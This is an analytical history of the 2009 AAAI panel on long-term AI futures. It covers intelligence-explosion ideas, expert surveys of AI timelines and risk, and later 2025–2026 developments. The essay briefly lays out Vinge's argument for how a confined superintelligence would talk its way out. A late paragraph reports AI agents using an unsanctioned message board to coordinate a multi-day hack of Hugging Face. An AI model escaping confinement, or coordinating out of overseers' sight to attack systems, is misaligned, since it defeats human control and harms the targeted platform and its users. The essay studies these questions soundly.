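# The AAAI Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and mainstream AI's view of long-term risk, 2009 to 2014

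## How the panel came about and how it worked

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 researchers who considered over 2008 and 2009 where artificial intelligence might lead and what their field should do about it. The panel met in person on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Bart Selman of Cornell University, issued a short interim report that August. The report was, on the whole, sceptical of runaway machine intelligence.

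The panel recurs in histories of AI risk because its members were successful researchers in mainstream AI and their written brief included the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Their conclusions therefore record what a group of experts thought a few years before neural networks transformed the field. Horvitz later proposed a successor to the panel, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University.

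*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as the field's oldest scientific society, and IJCAI, the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, as its oldest international conference. Mainstream AI here means the researchers who publish at such conferences, as distinct from the small groups that then worked on general machine intelligence or on its risks. Horvitz was central to the mainstream. He was AAAI's president from 2007 to 2009, and the research interests AAAI listed for him included reasoning under uncertainty, making decisions with limited computing power, and collaboration between people and computers. Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who both served on the panel, write that he intended "a largely field-internal reflection on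 the state of AI".

### The ideas in question

The oldest idea the panel had to consider came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He was in favour of it, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

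Good's argument gives a reason to think the loop could start, but it doesn't show how fast the loop would run or whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder to find.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, assumed that it would happen fast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought this intelligence could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or changes to human biology. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, later gave the word a much more optimistic meaning and brought it to a much larger audience. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually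 all domains of interest, however it is produced.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Vinge had considered the two obvious safeguards, confining the machine and building in rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, and thought that neither would work. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow channel to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also let them out. As for rules, he expected that any strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition would then favour whoever left them out. Unlike the argument about competition, the one about confinement assumes that the machine would want to get out,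 which a sceptic could reasonably dispute.

In 2009 very few people worked professionally on long-term AI risk. The main groups were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long argument, most of it from the months just before the Asilomar meeting. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute defended the prospect of a sudden intelligence explosion, and Robin Hanson, an economist associated with the Oxford institute, doubted it. Neither man was on Horvitz's panel.

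### The field as the panelists saw it

In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" in AI, and added that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, given the hopes of earlier years. Deployment, however, had sped up. Organisations were putting AI methods into real applications, a few of them very large, and toolkits were making the methods available to developers outside research laboratories. The chairs also noticed a growing interest in radical outcomes among non-experts. Some panelists felt that they were meeting amid a sense of urgency from outside the field, and the chairs cited a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*, as a sign of it.

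In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman gave a more technical account of why the field had felt slow. He recalled that researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something would "somehow" give the machine a description of its surroundings, but nothing did. Robots could not really see or hear, and even Stanley, the driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team raced in 2005, drove "blind". Many researchers had also moved away from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and turned out to need several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

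This was a decent reason to think superintelligence was far off, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI would progress. Selman himself remarked that the field had not predicted the revival of neural networks.

### The brief, the members and the method

In the terms of reference that AAAI published, Horvitz asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of potential AI successes, including the prospect that machines would reach or surpass human-level abilities. He asked for "a review and response to concerns about the potential for loss of human control", naming Good's writing on an intelligence explosion and Vinge's on the singularity. He also asked the panel to consider the social, legal and ethical effects of competent machines, and what researchers might do in advance, such as setting guidelines for research or policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

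The brief was slightly slanted, since the phrase "myths and potential realities of anxieties" suggested that part of the problem was anxiety, felt mostly by people outside the committee. Still, it left the answer open and called for more than reassurance. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) recalled asking each group to look for uncertainties and "rough edges", and to judge whether early action against them would be worthwhile.

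The 25 members, including the two chairs, were nearly all computer scientists. Besides Thrun, Grosz and Stone, they included Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, Alan Mackworth, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who had long written about the philosophy of AI, was among the few whose work extended beyond computer science. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on how to build machines that take moral considerations into account, observed in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had taken part. The panel also included nobody from the groups most worried about superintelligence. This is natural enough when a field examines itself, but it means that the panel considered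 the case for alarm without its main advocates.

Horvitz and Selman divided the members into three focus groups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired the group on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, which considered the intelligence explosion and loss of control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the group on potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University led the group on ethical and legal challenges.

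The name of Tambe's group changed during the study. AAAI's list gave it the subtitle "Nature and Timing", and IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, the programme entry for a briefing on 15 July 2009, still described the group's subject as the nature and timing of disruptive advances. In the interim report a month later, the chairs referred instead to a subgroup on "Shorter-Term Challenges" and gave no dates for human-level machines. They did not explain whether the panelists had tried to estimate dates and failed to agree, or had lost interest in the question.

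The panelists did most of their work by email and telephone over several months before the February weekend. The caption to AAAI's photograph of the Asilomar attendees names 19 people. It does not include six of the panelists, Etzioni, Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Mackworth and Stone, so the two people who would later lead AI100's first study seem to have contributed remotely. In August the chairs said a final report was still to come, but AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' short report and a set of slides.

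### The other Asilomar

The choice of Asilomar invited comparison with a meeting there in February 1975, when molecular biologists gathered to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing together genes from different species. The National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, traces the alarm to the early 1970s, when the biochemist Paul Berg was planning experiments with a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, pointed out that the recombinant molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, so he postponed the experiments. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium on such research until scientists could assess the hazards.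 All researchers observed the moratorium, although many protested against it.

The 1975 meeting therefore had to decide whether to lift the moratorium, and on what terms. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists to observe. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should continue under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976. For each kind of experiment, the guidelines specified a level of physical containment and how poorly the bacteria used had to survive outside the laboratory.

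Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolism, since both their meeting and the biologists' earlier one there concerned the social responsibility of scientists. They also hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable for the public as the biologists' had been. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The biologists had suddenly gained a new power over genetic material and were meeting under a moratorium, whereas AI was progressing steadily and no one was asking its researchers to stop any experiments.

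This argument is a reason not to hurry only as long as progress stays graceful, and it has no bearing on how dangerous a very capable machine would be. Selman later added a difference that does not depend on the pace of research. The DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to people in and around the laboratory, and sealing the laboratory greatly reduced that risk, but AI has no equivalent safeguard. Selman suggested that researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because face recognition already exists and driverless cars also need autonomy.

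### The newspapers

The public heard about the panel before the chairs published their report. On 25 July 2009 the *New York Times* published a story by its technology reporter John Markoff, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". *New Scientist* followed two days later with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", according to the list of coverage in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

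Most of the worries that Markoff attributed to the researchers differed from the one in the headline. They had paid particular attention to criminals who might exploit AI systems, and had also discussed threats to jobs. Mitchell told Markoff that he had arrived thinking Kurzweil's predictions were very wrong, as were those of Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had warned of catastrophe. The meeting changed his mind about a different issue, and he now wanted to speak out about the vast amounts of data that companies and governments collect on people's private lives.

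Readers took away opposite impressions of Markoff's front-page article. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, found it "a bit like a bad science fiction story" (Fortnow 2009, *The Singularity*). A blogger called JGF at first thought that the conference had been about near-term issues and did not sound very interesting. After the terms of reference appeared on AAAI's front page, JGF decided that the mission was more ambitious than Markoff had made it seem, and was impressed (JGF 2009, *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*). JGF had also guessed that Markoff took the history of the singularity from Wikipedia, but Markoff replied in the comments that he had learned it in his interview with Horvitz, the president of AAAI.

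At least one panel member, McAllester, believed in an intelligence explosion. McAllester, who chaired the group on control, told Fortnow that machines would definitely out-think people eventually, and that it could happen within the next couple of decades, though he would not commit to a date. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that an "AI chain reaction" would follow, in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. Good had expected machines to overtake people before the explosion, but McAllester thought computers would need the chain reaction before they could do everything that people can. Fortnow disagreed with all of it because he believed that people think in ways computers never can.

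## What the interim report concluded and how it argued

McAllester's belief in an AI chain reaction put him at odds with most of the panel, including, it seems, much of the group he chaired. In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The report summarised the work of all three focus groups in only a few pages, and its tone was cheerful. Panelists expected AI to do a great deal of good in healthcare, transport, education and scientific research.

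### Long-term outcomes

McAllester's group started from the hopes and fears of lay people. Panelists noticed that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the more ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. The chairs described a utopian view, which they associated with Kurzweil, and a catastrophic one. They said popular novels and films about robots escaping control had fuelled the catastrophic view.

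The chairs mentioned neither Good nor Vinge, although the brief had named both. They wrote that participants had "reviewed prior writings" on the intelligence explosion, without saying which writings or what was wrong with them. A reader who knew the subject only from the report could easily think the idea came from films.

Despite their scepticism, the panelists agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verification, in the strict sense, means proving that a program will stay within stated bounds on every input it could receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Such proof is difficult for ordinary software, and more so for a system that learns or that works in surroundings its designers can't fully describe. Selman returned to the idea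 about five years later, suggesting provable constraints on an AI system's behaviour, or separate AI modules to monitor it as it runs. He listed new and unpredictable environments among the obstacles. The panelists may have been able to agree on such research because people can want it without believing in an intelligence explosion.

Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the ways machine intelligence might accelerate. They expected this technical work to clarify how likely each variant was and what risks it carried.

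Finally, the group suggested that AI researchers tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". It also wanted them to explain how AI could improve people's lives, and to turn attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

### Nearer problems

Tambe's group worked on these shorter-term problems. One was privacy, where the panelists saw promise in AI methods that would let a company personalise its services while protecting its customers' data. Another was collaboration between people and machines. The panelists wanted systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty, and that could pass a task smoothly between automated reasoning and human control. The chairs presented this as a way to make machines better partners. It is also a modest version of the control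 problem, since a person can't sensibly overrule a machine without knowing its goals.

The group's most specific warning was about malicious use. The chairs knew of no one who had yet used AI advances maliciously, but they could easily imagine viruses and worms that learned, reasoned and drew on more and more sources of information about people. Such software might study a person or an organisation over a long period and then do something damaging, perhaps in secret. The panelists recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

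Waltz's group on ethics and law considered machines that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical therapy or targeting a weapon. They asked whether existing law was adequate for such machines, and in particular who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm. They also discussed how people would respond to machines that feign emotion, such as a robot or on-screen character that appears to care for someone but feels nothing. They didn't try to settle these questions, and recommended more research with the help of ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

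### The missing rationale

The chairs gave no probabilities or dates for the radical outcomes, although the brief had asked about timing. "Low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, over the next twenty years or over all of the future. The chairs didn't report a vote or say how many panelists disagreed. They also left out the rationale they proposed to share with the public.

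The omission matters because people doubt an intelligence explosion for different reasons. One researcher might think that human-level machines are centuries away. Another might expect them within decades but think that each improvement would be harder to find than the last, so progress would not keep accelerating. A third might accept that machines could improve themselves quickly and trust engineers to keep them under control. Little would be lost by waiting if the machines are centuries away, but engineers would need to start early if safety depends on their work. Panelists could have held any of these views and still agreed to the word "skepticism".

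The chairs also didn't answer the specific arguments in the writings that the brief had cited. They mentioned that researchers were working on behavioural controls that resembled Asimov's Laws of Robotics, but they didn't address Vinge's objection that competition would favour whoever left such rules out.

The group's call for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" is also in tension with its advice to tell everyone that one was unlikely. The chairs described an intelligence explosion as a time when computers "begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". Good's version was more demanding, because it started with a machine that already surpassed people. Under the chairs' looser wording, a machine of low intelligence that designed a slightly better one might count as the start of an explosion, so the panelists who asked for a better definition had a point.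 But if researchers still had to work out what the term covered and how likely each version was, it was too early to advise the field to call the likelihood low.

The panel can be defended on several grounds. The chairs were writing an interim summary and could reasonably have been saving the argument for the final report, which never appeared. The idea of an intelligence explosion was also vague, which was some reason to doubt it, and its proponents had the burden of making it precise. Nothing in the AI of 2009 looked like runaway improvement. Programs weren't designing their successors, and researchers were complaining that progress was slow. The panel also didn't tell anyone to stop thinking about the subject. Selman later said the general feeling was that it needed careful study but there was "no high urgency for immediate action", and recalled that the warnings, which came from outside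 AI, had seemed too alarmist.

The lack of evidence for an imminent intelligence explosion supports the panelists' doubts better than it supports their advice to reassure the public, which requires some positive reason to think that things will be fine. The panelists were also more cautious about malware, for which they recommended research before any evidence had appeared. They could have defended this difference by saying that malware already existed and security researchers knew how to begin, whereas nobody knew what a defence against superintelligence would look like. That distinction is fair, but it concerns how easy the problems are to work on, not how likely they are.

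### The dissenters

McAllester didn't share the comfort his group proposed to explain. In the conversation Fortnow reported in *The Singularity*, McAllester said that people would first notice how easy it had become to converse with computers when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and that computers would later be fun to talk to.

Nearly a year and a half later, a member of an online forum emailed McAllester to ask about progress in sharing the rationale, and in January 2011 posted McAllester's reply with his permission. McAllester wrote that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he himself thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades, and that he was trying his hardest to make it happen. He gave no rationale in the reply, but he did confirm that the wording had broad support, so it would be wrong to conclude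 that the chairs had misrepresented the panel.

The blog Slate Star Codex gathered more of McAllester's statements in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He had told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines able to design better versions of themselves were inevitable, and that the result would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his own blog, he recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of AI, used to say that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years. McAllester thought this was wise, and concluded that with so much uncertainty it was prudent to consider "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed to be good for people. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide a good test bed for ideas about making later systems friendly.

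McAllester saw the field's ignorance about timing as a reason to prepare. He hoped to cause the chain reaction himself, so he was not campaigning against AI.

Horvitz was less certain than the report he co-signed suggests. In an interview around the time of McAllester's email, he doubted that a virtual receptionist like the one he was building could lead to something that takes over the world, and compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But when the interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, adding that there had been a mix of views and that his own feelings were mixed too. The kite comparison is a good argument against one particular system improving by itself, but a weaker one against the field as a whole, since people did get from kites to the 747.

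In 2012 *Singularity Hypotheses*, a scholarly collection, reprinted AAAI's interim report with comments by two outsiders. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher at the University of Tennessee, was critical. He thought the report reflected disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, which had left researchers with a narrow idea of what AI was. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the not so distant future, probably inspired by neuroscience, and gave deep machine learning as an example of a promising niche. Selman's slides, from about two years later, list the success of deep learning among the reasons many researchers had changed their minds about the pace of AI.

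Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and ask what would follow. He asked how long people would have before they could no longer control the machines' evolution, and whether anyone could keep the technology from hostile groups. He pointed out that a machine could match human intelligence without being at all like a human, so its behaviour towards people would be hard to foresee. He admitted that nobody could answer these questions fully yet, but said that dismissing the scenarios might turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel gave no more argument for a coming breakthrough than the chairs had given against one, but he was asking only for open-mindedness, which needs less support.

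Vernor Vinge, whose idea of a singularity the panelists had doubted, was much gentler. He didn't mention their scepticism and listed the points he especially agreed with. One was that AI research is only a small part of a very large human undertaking, since demand for progress in computing, communication and automation comes from almost every direction. Another was the importance of better software and hardware for collaboration, which he considered, along with continued discussion, the most important measure for a good outcome. The panelists had listed collaboration as a shorter-term challenge. For Vinge, the same research was also relevant to the singularity, because he counted close links between people and machines among the routes to superhuman intelligence. He added that, unlike climate change, the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, and that more and more people would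 join in, "mostly for happy reasons".

### Malware since 2025

The warning about malware is the easiest of the panel's judgements to check, because the chairs described what they were worried about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an early example, a program called PROMPTSTEAL that a hacking group backed by the Russian government had used against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it prompted a large language model to write commands for collecting information about the computer and copying the user's documents. It ran whatever commands came back and sent the results to the attackers. Google's analysts had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. They described such malware as "still nascent". Another program they found, which used a model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software wouldn't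 recognise it, was still in development and couldn't yet compromise a device.

The following May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a model a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap and swipe. If the phone's owner tries to remove it, PROMPTSPY puts an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that tapping it does nothing. The group's analysts had also seen attackers use models to work out who reports to whom in the finance and security departments of large companies. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer.

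This is close to the secretive software and the study of "individuals and organizations" that the chairs had imagined. But they had pictured malware learning on its own over a long period, whereas in these cases people did the research by questioning a model.

Attackers have since automated more of the work. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google's researchers found a system that analyzes software updates to see which flaws they fix, then builds attacks on computers whose owners haven't installed the updates. It can attempt these attacks without a person directing each step. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, cautioned that attackers were still mostly targeting known flaws, though much faster and on a larger scale, and some of the AI-written attacks failed.

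The panelists were right about the kind of threat and right to want research before it arrived. They placed it in the "shorter term", and malware that consults a model as it runs appeared about sixteen years later.

### Self-improvement and control in 2026

The panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion is harder to check. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The signers found it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw "a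 real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signers described something very like the start of Good's loop, and some used his term. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in support of the letter that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within the next two years. In 2009 Selman and his colleagues felt the alarm was coming from outside AI, but by 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed a warning about it.

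The letter is not a survey, however. Mowshowitz quoted a rough count by Andrew Trask, who put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz also observed that the letter's careful wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the dangers. The signers were warning about an acceleration that might come, not reporting an intelligence explosion that had already happened.

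At least one serious incident involving control of AI systems has now occurred. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident falls well short of the large-scale loss of control that the panelists doubted, but it is a good example of the unexpected behaviour that they wanted verification research to prevent.

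None of this refutes the panelists, because they gave no time frame when they called an intelligence explosion unlikely. They were right if they meant within ten or fifteen years, but the question is still open if they meant ever. Even an explosion next year wouldn't prove that a low probability was unreasonable in 2009. The evidence does make their lack of concern harder to justify, because people who build the most advanced systems now treat rapid self-improvement as something to prepare for. The panel's advice also gave the public no way to tell when to become concerned again.

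McAllester at least predicted an order of events, and the first, easy conversation with computers, has happened. He thought machines might out-think people within a "couple of decades", a period that ends in 2029.

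## What AI researchers said they believed

The panel's chairs described their colleagues' mood without counting opinions. In the years after Asilomar, a few outsiders asked researchers directly about their views. The largest attempt was a questionnaire sent to 549 people between November 2012 and the spring of 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the results. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were both philosophers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom also wanted the results for his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

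### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups with very different leanings. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second group came from two conferences at Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), work that aims directly at machines with a broad, human-like range of abilities. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers and forwarded the request to its members. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's index of academic papers. They were older than the average academic, many were American, and most did technical work, so they are the closest match to the people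 Horvitz had invited to Asilomar.

In a short questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term because they thought "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would associate the survey with a particular camp. They first asked which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI, partly so that respondents would think about what it required before guessing when it would arrive. They then asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, if science continued without major disruption. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, or "never".

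For the remaining two questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI and within 30 years. Then they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", which means extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

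The table shows how much the answers varied by group. The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the last column gives means.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
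| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the answers to the last question as experts seeing about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That fairly describes the respondents as a whole, but 115 of the 170 came from the AGI and philosophy conferences. Among the most-cited authors, the figure was about one in five.

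The most-cited authors gave 2024 as their median year for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. They saw only a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI, which fits the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion quite well. Their 50% chance within 30 years fits less well, since it makes superintelligence as likely as not within about a generation of HLMI. They were mostly optimistic about outcomes, giving on average 20% to extremely good, 40% to good on balance, 19% to neutral, 13% to bad on balance and 8% to extremely bad.

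The typical author in this group may not have been worried, despite the average of 8%. If five of the 29 had said 46% and the rest zero, the average would still have been about 8%. The dates also look more certain than they were, because Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who answered "never". Across all four groups, 28 people gave that answer for the 90% date and seven for the 50% date. Yet nearly 18% of respondents had already ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", so some of them must have skipped the dates or given a year for something they thought no method would help to build.

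### The people who didn't reply

Seventy-one of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply, and their answers could have changed the result a great deal. The 29 who did reply gave the extremely bad outcome an average probability of 8%. If the other 71 had all said 0%, the average for all 100 would have been about 2.3%. If they had instead agreed with the AGI group's 24%, it would have been about 19%. Neither assumption is realistic, but both are compatible with the replies. Even the lower figure is roughly a one in forty chance of an existential catastrophe, given HLMI.

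Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely or confused would be less inclined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, told them that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire" and that the exercise was a waste of time. To check this, they picked 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied, at random, and pressed them by personal email. Two answered, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group's median. Müller and Bostrom cautiously concluded that they had found no support for the worry. But the other 15 still did not answer, so the check provides very little evidence about their views.

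The invitation may have made the problem worse. Müller and Bostrom kept loaded terms out of the questions, but they told recipients in the covering letter that the results would go into a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so researchers who thought the subject silly would have known the survey's purpose.

### Other polls

In the early 1970s, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" considered it negligible, and most of the rest considered it substantial. Concern about loss of control was therefore common among people close to AI decades before the panel attributed such concern largely to novels and films.

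A poll at AI@50, a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the meeting that gave AI its name, suggests less worry, or at least less expectation of human-level AI. The organisers used wireless voting devices to ask the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years. The organisers never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed a selection.

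Some of the difference between the 2006 and 2013 results must come from the wording of the questions rather than from a change of mind in the field. A machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence, so someone who believes that machines will never feel or understand anything could answer "never" at Dartmouth and still give a date for HLMI. On the same day, the Dartmouth organisers asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and only 14% of the votes were for "never". The voters were whoever had come to an anniversary conference, including all the living participants of the 1956 meeting, many other prominent researchers, a set of graduate students with military research funding and a few theorists. The totals do not show how the prominent researchers voted.

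Alexander Kruel got much earlier dates for human-level AI from interviews, most of them by email. In 2011 he began writing to academics on behalf of LessWrong, an online forum whose members took AI risk seriously. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) lists 37 interviewees, of whom 20 gave full numerical answers about human-level AI. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Kruel had asked about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which is a narrower standard than AI that can do most human jobs.

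He also asked how likely human extinction would be if somebody built a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe. Most of his interviewees seem to have found extinction implausible even then. Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, Tim Finin put it at one in a thousand, and Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer was the exception among the answers AI Impacts quotes. He thought people would certainly lose their dominance and would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

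According to the template on LessWrong, Kruel's emails had the subject line "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence" and asked permission to publish the answers. People who replied were willing to discuss the topic publicly under their own names, which could attract enthusiasts and make academics with reputations to protect more cautious. The interviewees included Nils Nilsson, a veteran of mainstream AI, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Of the 27 whose predictions were detailed enough for a later dataset, ten were AGI researchers, a far larger share than in the field as a whole, which would tend to make the predicted dates earlier.

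### Three conversations in 2014

Polls of this kind record what people expected but rarely why. The best source for researchers' reasons is a set of interviews that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, conducted in early 2014 while looking into the social implications of AI. Its staff spoke to two members of the panel, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, and to Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook and had not been on the panel. GiveWell published summaries of the conversations, so the wording is not always the researchers' own.

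Mitchell thought risks from very advanced AI were probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He considered computer viruses and privacy more serious concerns. Part of his argument was that criminals gain from making viruses more damaging, whereas researchers have little reason to build an AI that threatens society.

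Mitchell could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run. His own Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that taught itself language from the world around it, was passive, but there was interest in letting such systems act, perhaps by sending emails or hosting web pages. People could mostly understand what current systems learned and why they made their decisions, but more sophisticated ones might be harder to follow. A system that for some reason had a motive to hide what it was doing could behave in harmful and unexpected ways. Mitchell thought it sensible to consider these questions "at least a little bit", and said there was little focused discussion of them apart from Horvitz's panel.

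Russell described the incentives differently. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said that a marginal improvement in AI could be worth billions of dollars, and warned of a race like the one over nuclear weapons. Mitchell was talking about the incentive to build dangerous AI, while Russell was talking about the incentive to build powerful AI. Mitchell's argument is reassuring if powerful AI is easy to keep safe, but if it isn't, the race Russell described would produce dangerous AI even if nobody wanted it.

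Dietterich saw no evidence that an intelligence explosion, a chain reaction of machine improvement, was likely, though he did not rule one out. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) gives his technical reason, which is that systems that learn from experience fill up their memory. CALO, a military-funded assistant program he had worked on in the 2000s, could run for only about a week before its disks were full, and very few people were studying how a machine should forget. This is a good reason to doubt that a program like CALO could set off an intelligence explosion by learning more and more. It is a much weaker objection to Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better machine, because the new machine could have more memory or use it better.

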